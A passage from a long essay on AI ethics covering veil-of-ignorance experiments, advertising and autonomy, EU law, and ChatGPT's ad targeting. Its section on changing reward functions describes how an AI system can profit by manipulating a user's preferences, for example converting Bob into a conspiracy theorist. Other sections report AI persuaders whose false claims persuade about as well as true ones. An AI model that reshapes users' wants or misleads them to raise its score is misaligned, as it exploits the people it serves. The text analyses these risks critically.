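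Gabriel also suggests using Rawls's *veil of ignorance*. Behind this imaginary veil, people choose principles without knowing their position in society or their moral beliefs, so they can't favour themselves. Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off, while Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever produced the most benefit overall.

### The veil in the laboratory

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies that tested a simple version of the veil on 2,508 people. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus, and some players' fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose a rule for an AI assistant that could help with the harvest. One rule was "Collect as many trees as possible", which helped people with good fields, and the other was to collect trees for the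 most disadvantaged players. Some participants chose behind the veil, before learning which field they had, and the others chose after learning it. The other three players in each group were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human.

The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the worst-off. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high behind the veil.

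| Study | People recruited | Set-up | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the harvest | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Players harvested trees in a real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Players knew that the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Rules labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No clear effect |

The first study's striking figure is imprecise, since the data are consistent with anything from about 3 to 38. The larger studies give a better estimate of the effect. The last study suggests that the veil's effect depends on wording, because the veil did not clearly change the choices of people who saw only charts of who got what, with no description of the rules.

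To test whether people would stand by their choice, the researchers then assigned each participant a new field at random and asked which rule they would want for another round. The most informative answers came from people who had benefited from their rule and would now lose by keeping it. Among them, in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen from behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that rule, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. Only about 30% of those who had chosen the largest harvest kept their rule, whether or not they had chosen it behind the veil. The veil therefore made people more willing to keep helping the disadvantaged when they would lose by it, but not more stubborn in general. However, the fourth and fifth studies found no clear difference in how often people stood by their choices.

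Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works by making people consider fairness. In the first study, whether people cited fairness to explain their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk. This probably overstates the role of fairness, because people explained their choices afterward, and those who had just helped the worst-off were likely to call that fair. Still, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often in four of the five studies, including the one where the veil didn't clearly change their choices.

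Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers led the work, presented the veil as a tool for fairer decisions. The researchers were more cautious in PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), saying that they had tested one harvesting scenario and that how to choose values by a fair and inclusive process was still an open question. They had also recruited people living in Britain and offered them only two rules. More importantly for advertising and weapons, everybody in the game wanted the same harmless thing, and neither rule allowed the AI to trick a player or burn a rival's field.

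### Behind the veil, with advertisements and armies

Suppose people behind the veil must choose how to fund an online service. The invented figures show how well each option would serve four people they might turn out to be.

| Option | Poor user | Rich user | Small advertiser | User with a gambling problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements based on tracking | 6 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Advertisements matched to the page | 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
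| Subscription with no advertisements | 1 | 9 | 3 | 5 |

With only the first three people, tracking is best under both Rawls's rule, because it leaves the worst-off person with the most, 6 units, and Harsanyi's, because it produces the highest total, 20. Including the gambler reverses both results, because tracking lets casinos find him. Advertisements matched to the page now leave the worst-off person with the most, 4 units, and produce the highest total, 22 against 21 for tracking. The veil hides which person you will be, but somebody still has to decide which people to include. A company could therefore get the answer it wanted by leaving out the gambler, even if it followed the rest of the procedure honestly.

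*Unit 5*, a textbook chapter on justice, acknowledges merit in the related criticism that the veil abstracts too much from real life, but defends the veil as a way to notice how our own concerns bias us. It is also unclear whether an advertising company has to meet the standard. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that some scholars apply Rawls's principles only to institutions backed by legal force, which would leave out private companies.

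Rawls applied the veil of ignorance to war in *A Theory of Justice*. He imagined representatives of states who don't know how large or powerful their own countries are, and he thought they would accept a right of self-defence along with limits on how to fight. This is plausible, since nobody would want to find that they represented a small country that was forbidden to resist. He also allowed that someone might accept that a war could be just in theory but refuse to fight in the wars that states are likely to wage.

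Which of these conclusions applies to an AI weapon depends heavily on how well it works. Suppose attacks on ten undefended towns would kill 50 people in each, or 500 in all. If the towns install automated defences, only two attacks go ahead, but each kills 100 people. Each time the defences mistake a harmless flight for an attack, they start a battle that kills another 100. With two such mistakes, the defences save 100 lives overall. With three, the death toll is the same as without them, and with four it is 100 higher. People behind the veil would need to know the error rate before choosing, but perhaps nobody will know it until a war has started.

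Rawls's rule about the worst-off cannot rank the options here, even if people know all the numbers, because someone is killed under every option and no one is worse off than the people killed. To distinguish the options, a chooser has to consider how many people are killed or who is responsible for their deaths. Counting deaths reintroduces much of Harsanyi's approach, while assigning responsibility depends on the dispute about who started the war.

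### Standards for a job

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes different standards for AI systems with different jobs, rather than one set of principles for all AI. It objects to treating preferences as the foundation of alignment, because people often construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change with the setting. Someone may want blunt criticism from an editor and encouragement from a friend, so a general-purpose assistant can't use a single ranking to decide how to treat them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want that assistant to follow the standards of a good assistant, and a more specialized system to follow the standards of its task. They want everyone with a relevant stake to negotiate and agree on these standards.

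This suits advertising fairly well. People already expect a salesperson, but not a doctor, to praise a product. A system that places labelled advertisements could follow the standards of honest selling, while a system that gives medical advice would follow stricter ones. Negotiation would have to include the people who see the advertisements as well as those who buy and sell them. The viewers could demand limits on the tracking they accept in return for a free service.

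The approach also has a precedent in war. States that might fight each other have negotiated treaties on how to treat prisoners and civilians without agreeing on who deserves to win. An AI adviser could similarly follow the standards of a lawful officer. But the civilians who would be under fire rarely take part in such talks, and an army already at war is unlikely to give its enemies a say in how its weapons work.

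A standard for doing a job well also doesn't show that anyone should do the job. We could describe what makes a good executioner and still think there shouldn't be executioners. People who oppose tracking or autonomous weapons altogether reject the role itself and may refuse to negotiate about how to perform it. They can veto any agreement that requires their consent, and an agreement that doesn't require it is no longer among everyone with a stake.

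### A floor under the agreement

A fair procedure can also produce a bad agreement if the participants have bad values. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, make this objection to negotiated standards. They want AI to pursue competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within firm limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call this a "floor". They would let AI adapt to different cultures above the floor, for example in how directly it speaks or how much weight it gives to family, but not go below it to please users.

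Their case rests partly on evidence that many people accept things that most AI companies condemn. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe is never justifiable. Some of their other evidence is weaker, because people can report that something is common while hating it. In the surveys they cite, roughly nine in ten people in four Arab countries said that getting jobs through personal connections is common, and 68% of Europeans said that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

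Pluralists, who want AI to reflect the variety of human values, can reply that the floor is one more contested set of values. Someone might rank loyalty or respect for elders above candour, and regard the proposed floor as a Western tradition presented as neutral. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence comes from within a tradition, but answer that each part of the floor has a test other than popularity. We can check accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against the system's own beliefs, and lawfulness by whether enforcement is predictable. But we can also measure obedience, so being measurable is not enough to show that a value should always come first.

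They compare their proposal with Yudkowsky's. His AI would tell kind lies if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of them, but theirs still would not. Their floor is also easier to start using, since developers can check a model's accuracy today but can't yet work out what an idealised version of anyone would want.

Kazeev and Phan let an AI write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. This is sensible, but it doesn't fit easily with their own definition of honesty, which also forbids misleading or strategically incomplete answers given to win approval. Most advertisements are strategically incomplete because they leave out the advantages of rival products. Kazeev and Phan admit that full strictness is impractical, since users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a pitch. They settle for a standard somewhat higher than that of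 the surrounding society. That standard would rule out false advertisements, but it wouldn't settle whether a truthful advertisement may be targeted using someone's browsing history.

The floor produces a stranger result in war. Armies may lawfully deceive each other with decoys and false radio messages, and such tricks can save lives on both sides. An AI that must never assert what it believes to be false couldn't write the false message, but it could accurately help to aim a lawful missile at the same soldiers. Its makers might add a ban on helping to kill. Kazeev and Phan do allow safety limits on lawful but harmful requests, but they don't say where those limits should fall for an army. They would let AI adapt to people's values where no outside test favours one side and the floor isn't at stake. The dispute between pacifists and defenders of limited force may well be such a case. An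 assistant could explain both positions to a minister, but a system in control of a weapon would still need an instruction on whether to fire.

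## When does targeted advertising respect the person it targets?

Advertising tells people what is for sale and saves them the trouble of looking. Suppose one of five shops sells an air purifier for 85 units while the other four charge 100, and each visit to a shop takes time and bus fare worth 5 units. Someone who tries the shops in random order needs three visits on average to find the cheap one, which uses up 15 units. With an advertisement that gives the price, the shopper needs only one visit and saves 10. The cheap shop also has more reason to cut its price if people will hear about it. The economist Lee Benham found in 1972 that Americans paid more for glasses in states that banned opticians from advertising.

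Targeting can increase this benefit. A firm that makes wheelchairs for tennis players can't afford to advertise on national television, but it can afford to reach people who read about wheelchair tennis. Targeted advertising also pays for services that many people could not otherwise afford. And it is a form of speech. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down a Virginia law that stopped pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices, partly because patients had a strong interest in knowing them.

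These are good reasons to allow advertising, but they don't show that a particular advertisement treats its audience well. The benefit of a free map service doesn't excuse a casino that helps pay for it by targeting a compulsive gambler. The Supreme Court's point about patients also does little to justify an advertisement that contains no information.

An honest advertisement can still leave a lot out. In an essay reprinted in Vaidya's *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer*, the philosopher Tibor Machan argues that merchants must not lie but needn't mention that another shop is cheaper. After all, job applicants don't list their rejections on their CVs. He makes an exception for facts essential to the product. Selling a tyre without disclosing a dangerous defect amounts to a lie, because a tyre is supposed to work on the road.

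Machan's argument suits buyers and sellers who meet as strangers on roughly equal terms. He accepts that, on an egalitarian view like Rawls's, a merchant's duties may change when the merchant learns that a customer has some special disadvantage. The data behind targeted advertising can easily reveal such a disadvantage.

### Who creates the want?

In *The Dependence Effect* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith challenges the idea that businesses simply supply what people want. He imagines demons that fill a man each morning with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. If the demons came uninvited, we should applaud anyone who found him the goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and his purchases only stirred them up, he might be better off with fewer demons.

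In *The Dependence Effect*, Galbraith argued that if making and selling goods also creates the desire for them, the strength of that desire is not a reason to make them, because production then "only fills a void that it has itself created". He did not object to silly wants as such.

In *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith also linked advertising to debt, arguing that it creates desires in people who can satisfy them only by borrowing. American consumer debt, not counting mortgages, rose by 55% between 1952 and 1956, while disposable income rose by about 21%. These figures fit his account, but they don't show that advertising caused the borrowing, since lenders were also offering easier terms.

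The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He agreed that we learn most of our wants from other people, and thought that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. But he denied that this makes learned wants unimportant. If wants created by producers were worthless, he argued, literature would be too, because nobody wanted novels before there were any, and schools deliberately teach children to enjoy them.

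Hayek conceded that if a producer could determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusion would have some validity. He thought no producer could, because each one competes with all the others, and consumers also learn from their neighbours. Galbraith himself joked that advertisers might one day become so loud that nobody could hear any of them. In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, the economist Murray Rothbard added that Galbraith had asserted without evidence that producers create wants.

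Hayek is right that a want can be learned and still matter, but his argument from competition is less reassuring about targeted advertising. Rivals can answer a poster that a whole town sees, and neighbours can laugh at it, but they can't do either when only one person sees the advertisement. How much this matters depends on how far a private message can change what somebody wants.

### Arrington and Crisp on autonomy

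Even if advertisers don't determine our wants, they may interfere with our *autonomy*, our capacity to govern our own choices. In *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), the philosopher Robert Arrington examined four ways they might do this and concluded that they seldom do. Crisp disagreed on all four in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987).

Arrington first asked whether a desire prompted by an advertisement is really the person's own. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he counted a desire as a person's own if they want to have it and act on it. By this test, the desire to steal is not a kleptomaniac's own if they hate having it. But when Arrington sees an advertisement for hair dye and wants to look young again, he is happy to want this, so the desire is his own. Crisp answered that most of us also want not to be manipulated without our knowledge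 and for no good reason, so we would disown a desire if we knew that an advertisement had given it to us in this way. We may keep buying the product, but that could simply mean the manipulation worked.

The next test was whether the desire is rational. A lipstick advertisement that promises "adventure in paradise" seems to encourage a foolish choice. Arrington replied that buyers may want the feeling of adventure, and that the feeling is real if the lipstick provides it. Crisp doubted that buyers could accept this as their reason. He thought an advertisement that openly told people to use a lipstick if they felt adventurous would fail, because the technique relies on a link that buyers haven't noticed.

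Arrington judged whether a purchase was freely chosen by asking whether a good reason to refuse would have stopped the buyer. Someone who buys a sports car knowing that the family will go hungry has acted compulsively, but most people who admire the car don't buy it. Crisp thought that Arrington's account of freedom demanded too little, because a man could be made to dance by electrodes in his brain and still explain that he enjoys dancing.

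Finally, Arrington said that to control people, one must intend to bring about every condition needed for them to act. On this view, advertisers influence people without controlling them, because they rely on desires people already have, such as a desire for youth. Crisp instead defined control as causing people to act for reasons they couldn't accept as good. By this standard, brainwashing is control because its victims couldn't go on holding their beliefs if they learned where those beliefs came from, as a student could.

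Crisp's standard is better, because Arrington's would excuse almost any manipulator who used an existing desire. But Crisp applied it too broadly when he condemned all persuasive advertising, including repetition and glamorous images. Both philosophers used the example of a New Jersey cinema that supposedly sold more ice cream by flashing messages too quickly for the audience to notice. The best-known claim of this kind came from the market researcher James Vicary, who later admitted that he had too little data to draw any meaningful conclusion. Most advertising is much easier to notice. Someone who buys perfume after seeing a film star wear it probably knows that it won't make them a film star. Theodore Levitt, a business professor whom Arrington quotes, thought that people buy cosmetics partly for the hope. In *The Pleasures of Persuasion*, the writer Virginia Postrel ridicules the idea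 that consumers are passive dupes.

The economist Phillip Nelson offered a different defence, that buyers can learn something even from an empty advertisement. Suppose a firm spends 10 units on advertising for each customer it wins and earns 4 on each sale. If a customer likes the product and buys it five times, the firm makes 20 − 10 = 10. If the customer dislikes it and never returns, the firm loses 6. Only firms with good products can afford to advertise heavily, so heavy advertising is a sign of quality. Crisp objected that this works only if customers judge the product on its merits. If advertising alone can bring them back, a firm with a bad product can afford to advertise heavily too.

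Targeting makes Nelson's defence even weaker. If better data reduces the cost of winning a customer from 10 units to 3, the firm with the disappointing product makes 4 − 3 = 1 unit on each customer, even though none of them returns. People who see a targeted advertisement also can't tell how many others have seen it, so they can't judge how much the firm spent.

### Four advertisements

Crisp's concern with hidden influence applies well to online advertising. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Such manipulation may cost the person money, but they consider the damage to autonomy more serious.

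The most troubling example in *Online Manipulation* (2019) is a report by journalists that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Facebook denied offering this kind of targeting. Whether or not the report was accurate, such an advertisement would be worse than one for running shoes.

The following invented advertisements are all targeted, and none contains a false statement.

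| Advertisement | Is the influence hidden? | Does it exploit a weakness? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man searches for a bedroom purifier and sees one with its price and the room size it suits | No | No | Informative |
| A woman who reads about interior design sees the purifier in a beautiful, sunlit room | Only slightly | Probably not | Persuasive but acceptable |
| A system learns that a man buys impulsively when tired, and shows him a one-hour discount at 1 a.m. | Yes | Yes | Manipulative |
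| A system infers that a girl of 15 feels worthless, and shows her a skin cream with pictures of admired classmates | Yes | Yes, and a serious one | Exploitative |

We can test whether a method is covert by imagining that we explain it to the person. Telling the first man that he sees the purifier because he searched for one would change nothing. Telling the tired man that the system waited until he was least able to resist would probably annoy him and might well put him off. The woman might react either way, since she probably knows, as most people do, that advertisers use attractive rooms, but not how they chose this one for her.

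The definition doesn't cover everything that is wrong with advertising. A company could openly tell the girl that it targets unhappy teenagers, and she might buy the cream anyway. The influence would no longer be covert, but the company would still be exploiting her. Some weaknesses are acceptable to target, as when a restaurant advertises pizza to hungry people. It matters how serious the weakness is and whether the product helps with it. A charity that used the same data to offer the girl free counselling would also be targeting her at a vulnerable moment, but in order to help her.

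### When an advertisement changes what a person wants

Suppose someone would pay at most 5 units for a kitchen gadget priced at 10. An advertisement raises that limit to 12, so they buy the gadget. The purchase is worth 5 − 10 = −5 by their old preference and 12 − 10 = +2 by their new one. An AI system that chooses advertisements by how satisfied customers are afterwards will record a gain of 2 and choose similar advertisements again.

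We can't tell from these figures whether the advertisement was manipulative. Perhaps the gadget opens jars with one hand, the buyer has arthritis, and they learned something useful from the advertisement. Or perhaps it made them ashamed of their old-fashioned kitchen. In either case their valuation goes from 5 to 12. A system that sees only the valuations, or only the sale, can't distinguish the two cases.

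Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem mathematically. Most alignment methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how good it is for them. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on θ (theta), the person's state of mind, which includes their beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences. Whenever the system acts, it may change θ along with the rest of the world. Under a rule called real-time reward, the system tries to maximise

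*R*(θ₀, step 0) + *R*(θ₁, step 1) + *R*(θ₂, step 2) + …

where *R* is the score and θ₁ is the person's state of mind at step 1. This seems sensible, because it judges each moment by what the person wants at the time. But it also rewards the system for giving people preferences that are easier to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At first he hates conspiracy material and scores it at −100. After the system changes him, he scores each further piece at +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though he initially wanted never to see such material.

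They compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count. The table applies each rule to the kitchen gadget, assuming the buyer's valuation would have stayed at 5 without the advertisement.

| Rule | Which preferences count | Result for the gadget | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the buyer has at each moment | +2, so advertise | Rewards making people easier to please |
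| Final reward | Those the buyer ends up with | +2, so advertise | Ignores what the person wanted before |
| Initial reward | Those the buyer started with | −5, so don't advertise | Can trap people in their early views |
| Natural shifts | Those the buyer would have had without the system | −5, so don't advertise | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the system may not change them | Don't advertise | May leave the system with little it can do |
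| Myopic reward | Current ones, one step at a time | No preference, since showing the advertisement scores 0 in itself | Still rewards tricks that pay off at once |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to choose |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those the buyer could have | −5 by the old preference, so don't advertise | May forbid everything except doing nothing |

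The initial-reward rule protects the buyer who was shamed into buying, but it also keeps useful news from the buyer with arthritis. It can even produce changes the person comes to hate. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

Privileged reward, which includes Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, would distinguish between the two gadget buyers only if the designer could work out which desire would survive reflection.

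The last rule, the most cautious, allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every preference the person could come to have. If the gadget cost 4 instead of 10, the purchase would be worth 1 by the old preference and 8 by the new one, so the system could advertise it. Bob's case has no such solution, because he wants opposite things in his two states of mind.

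Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks only at the next click may favour misleading headlines, because it doesn't count the trust it will lose. Planning further ahead would account for this loss, but would also make slow campaigns worthwhile. For example, if a campaign annoys someone by 20 units and then adds 2 units of satisfaction each month, a system that plans six months ahead will reject it, but one that plans a year ahead will run it. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change a person if the changed person would score higher on average than the unchanged person ever could.

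Carroll and colleagues conclude that none of the eight rules is satisfactory, but they point out that people help one another acceptably without a perfect theory. An advertising company doesn't need one either. It can forbid its system to use certain methods, such as timing offers for when someone is tired. That would stop some manipulation without anyone deciding which of the buyer's preferences is the true one.

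### How strong is the influence?

In 2017 the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues reported three field experiments that reached about 3.5 million Facebook users. They inferred people's personalities from their Facebook likes, then showed them advertisements written for a particular personality, such as a lively one for extraverts. Matching the advertisement to the person raised clicks by up to 40% and purchases by up to 50%. But in one experiment, about 3 million women saw the beauty advertisements and 390 bought something, so the matching produced far less than one extra sale per thousand viewers.

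Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson argued in 2018 that even the relative gains were uncertain. Facebook hadn't assigned the advertisements at random. Its software tries to show each one to the people most likely to respond, so the matched advertisements might have reached keener customers. The experiments suggest that psychological targeting can help sell things, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

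AI systems can now hold a conversation instead of showing a slogan. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each type of persuader moved their views, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

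| Persuader | Preparation | Shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
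| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The human experts had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had also chosen the issues. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

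This complicates Crisp's distinction between informative and persuasive advertising. The AI persuaded people with information, which ought to be the respectable method, but its false claims were about as persuasive as its true ones. People who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied. An advertiser could therefore overwhelm a customer's judgement with facts, or claims that look like facts, without using hidden images or appeals to vanity.

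Personal data may matter less to persuasion than people fear. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and others, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions up to 27%, and both had a larger effect than tailoring the arguments to the individual. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But these experiments tested political arguments, and knowing when someone is tired or lonely may help a seller more than knowing someone's age and party helps a campaigner.

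In the fourth experiment of the 2026 study, participants could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. That is a large difference for a worthy cause, but giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than buying a car.

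The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again in September 2026. Among those who had discussed policies and answered the follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, the donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new choice.

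If the kitchen gadget buyer's valuation faded as much as these political attitudes did, they would keep about 14% of the 7-unit increase and value the gadget at roughly 6. The purchase would then be worth −4 to them instead of +2. A system would record a success if it asked for a rating on the day of delivery, but a regret if it asked ten months later. Satisfaction is a less misleading measure if the system waits long enough to ask, though an advertiser could repeat the message whenever the desire began to fade.

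Paid volunteers who agree to talk for 14 minutes aren't typical of people who see advertisements. The experiments also didn't include experienced salespeople or test conversations in which a company uses someone's private data to sell them something. Most advertisements get a few seconds of attention, so their effects are probably much smaller. The results are more relevant to chatbots, where people already have long conversations and advertising has begun to appear, including in ChatGPT.

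### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, whose bans have applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also prohibits systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a way likely to do significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

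The Digital Services Act covers online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, with exemptions for small firms. Under Article 26, a platform must label advertisements, say who paid for them and explain the main reasons a person is seeing them. It may not target advertisements using profiles based on sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Article 28 forbids advertising based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

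Platforms may still target adults using less sensitive data, such as an interest in running, if they comply with data protection law. They may also show children advertisements based on the page's content rather than on data about the child. So the purifier advertisements that respond to a search or show a beautiful room are generally lawful. The skin cream advertisement is unlawful if it appears on a covered platform that knows the girl is 15. If she were 19, the ban on profiling minors would not protect her, and the advertisement's legality might depend on whether guessing that she feels worthless counts as using data about her health.

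The late-night discount is harder to classify. The system exploits the man's tiredness, which isn't one of the weaknesses that Article 5 lists. Doing so may count as a manipulative technique, but buying an unnecessary purifier is unlikely to be a significant harm unless he is short of money or the system does this to him every week. General consumer law might still apply, particularly if the discount doesn't really end after an hour. On Susser and colleagues' account, the system has wronged him even if he loses nothing. Article 5 mostly doesn't prohibit that kind of wrong, which gives ordinary advertisers some certainty but also lets a company manipulate many people as long as it harms each of them only a little.

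## Can an AI assistant serve users and advertisers at once?

A man who can't sleep because his bedroom is too stuffy may ask ChatGPT for help. Opening a window might be enough, but a firm that sells air purifiers would pay to reach him at that moment. OpenAI has to decide how much the firm's interests should affect what he sees.

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads*, they have since reached more than 40 countries. People on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan see them, usually below the answer. ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), so even a slight preference for sellers could affect a great many purchases.

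### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

OpenAI says the system that writes ChatGPT's answers doesn't choose the advertisements. A separate language model, called the "orchestrator", reads the conversation and looks for something the user might want to buy. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* retells an example that OpenAI's engineers published in October 2026. A user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite, then about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator may write the search query "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although the user never connected the two subjects. The system retrieves advertisements that match the query, filters and scores them, and enters the best in an auction. Sometimes it shows no advertisement, which the engineers also count as a success.

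OpenAI staff told the trade publication AdExchanger that the orchestrator first checks whether an advertisement has value for the user, and considers the advertiser's interests only if it does. For example, it wouldn't offer a rental car to a traveller who plans to drive their own. It also considers which brands the user seems to prefer, how likely they are to click or buy, and the quality of the advertiser's web page.

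OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT the basics* describes the last step as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In an ordinary second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders have little reason to understate what a click is worth to them. Auctions commonly add relevance by multiplying each bid by a relevance score. Suppose one shoe firm bids $5 a click and has a relevance score of 0.4, while another bids $3 and has a score of 0.8. The second firm wins with a weighted bid of 2.4 against 2. It pays $2.50 a click, which is just enough to match its rival's weighted bid (2 ÷ 0.8).

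OpenAI also has written policies about where advertisements may appear. ChatGPT receives millions of requests a minute, too many for staff to check, so engineers turn the policies into machine learning models that classify conversations. They train these models, for example, to distinguish people discussing their own mental health, who should see no advertisements, from people learning about mental illness in general, who may see some. The company has therefore encoded the value of selling as the auction's objective and limited it with written rules.

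### The promises and their limits

OpenAI's published advertising principles state that advertisements are labelled, kept separate from answers and do not influence what ChatGPT says. Advertisers don't see conversations, and the company doesn't sell them users' data. Users can turn off personalisation or pay for a plan without advertisements, and OpenAI says it does not try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* adds that people on the Free plan can opt out of advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day.

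OpenAI also promises to keep advertisements out of sensitive conversations, including those about a user's health or politics. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether a language model can recognise all of these among billions of personal questions. Even a good classifier will miss some. If people had 10 million conversations a day about their own mental health, a classifier that recognised 99% of them would still leave 100,000 open to advertisers. Some people also ask about depression "for a friend" when they mean themselves.

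Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, tested ChatGPT's ad targeting for the news site 404 Media by buying two advertisements. Both warned people that ChatGPT isn't private and that OpenAI hires humans to read chats. Cox described suitable conversations to OpenAI, such as those about privacy, and the system uses this description as a hint. He also found that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. Search Engine Journal's *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting* reports that advertisers can use a list to reach the people on it, exclude them, or bid more for them.

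OpenAI told Cox that it usually deletes the uploaded files within 24 hours, and that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can target it. Advertisers can use smaller lists only to exclude people. This minimum stops someone from targeting an ad only at a former partner, but by itself it wouldn't stop a lender from uploading the details of 25,000 people who are behind on their bills.

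404 Media also reported that users still see advertisements after turning off personalisation. OpenAI states on its help page that the system then stops using other chats and the user's advertising history, but still matches advertisements to the current chat. This resembles showing running shoes beside an article about marathons, which many people who dislike tracking would accept. However, a chat can reveal much more than a choice of article. Someone may explain over twenty messages why their marriage is failing and what rent they can afford, often because they assume the assistant has nothing to sell.

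MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports a further change since Cox's test: OpenAI can now automatically alter an advertiser's headline, adjust its link or translate its text to make the advertisement more relevant. If OpenAI judged the new headlines mainly by clicks, they might show some of the dishonesty that El and Zou found in models trained to sell. The company has so far held firm against telling advertisers which prompts led to their advertisements, and told Adweek that they should not expect such reports.

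### Who pays for free answers?

OpenAI defends advertising mainly as a way to give AI to people who can't pay for it. In AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*, the executive Benji Shomair says that the company can't bring AI to everyone without an advertising business. This is a serious argument. A student who can't afford a subscription may learn a great deal from a free assistant and lose very little by seeing, under advice about her CV, an advertisement for a graphic design program she might even want.

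The argument against advertising concerns what OpenAI will want later. AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* reports that ChatGPT's advertising revenue recently reached a rate of $1 billion a year and that OpenAI's goal is $100 billion by 2030. Spread over 1.2 billion weekly users, the present rate is about 83 cents per person per year, and the goal is about $83. These figures are rough, because many users never see an advertisement and the number of users may grow. But to increase revenue a hundredfold, OpenAI would have to reach far more people, show them more advertisements or charge more for each one, for example by improving its targeting.

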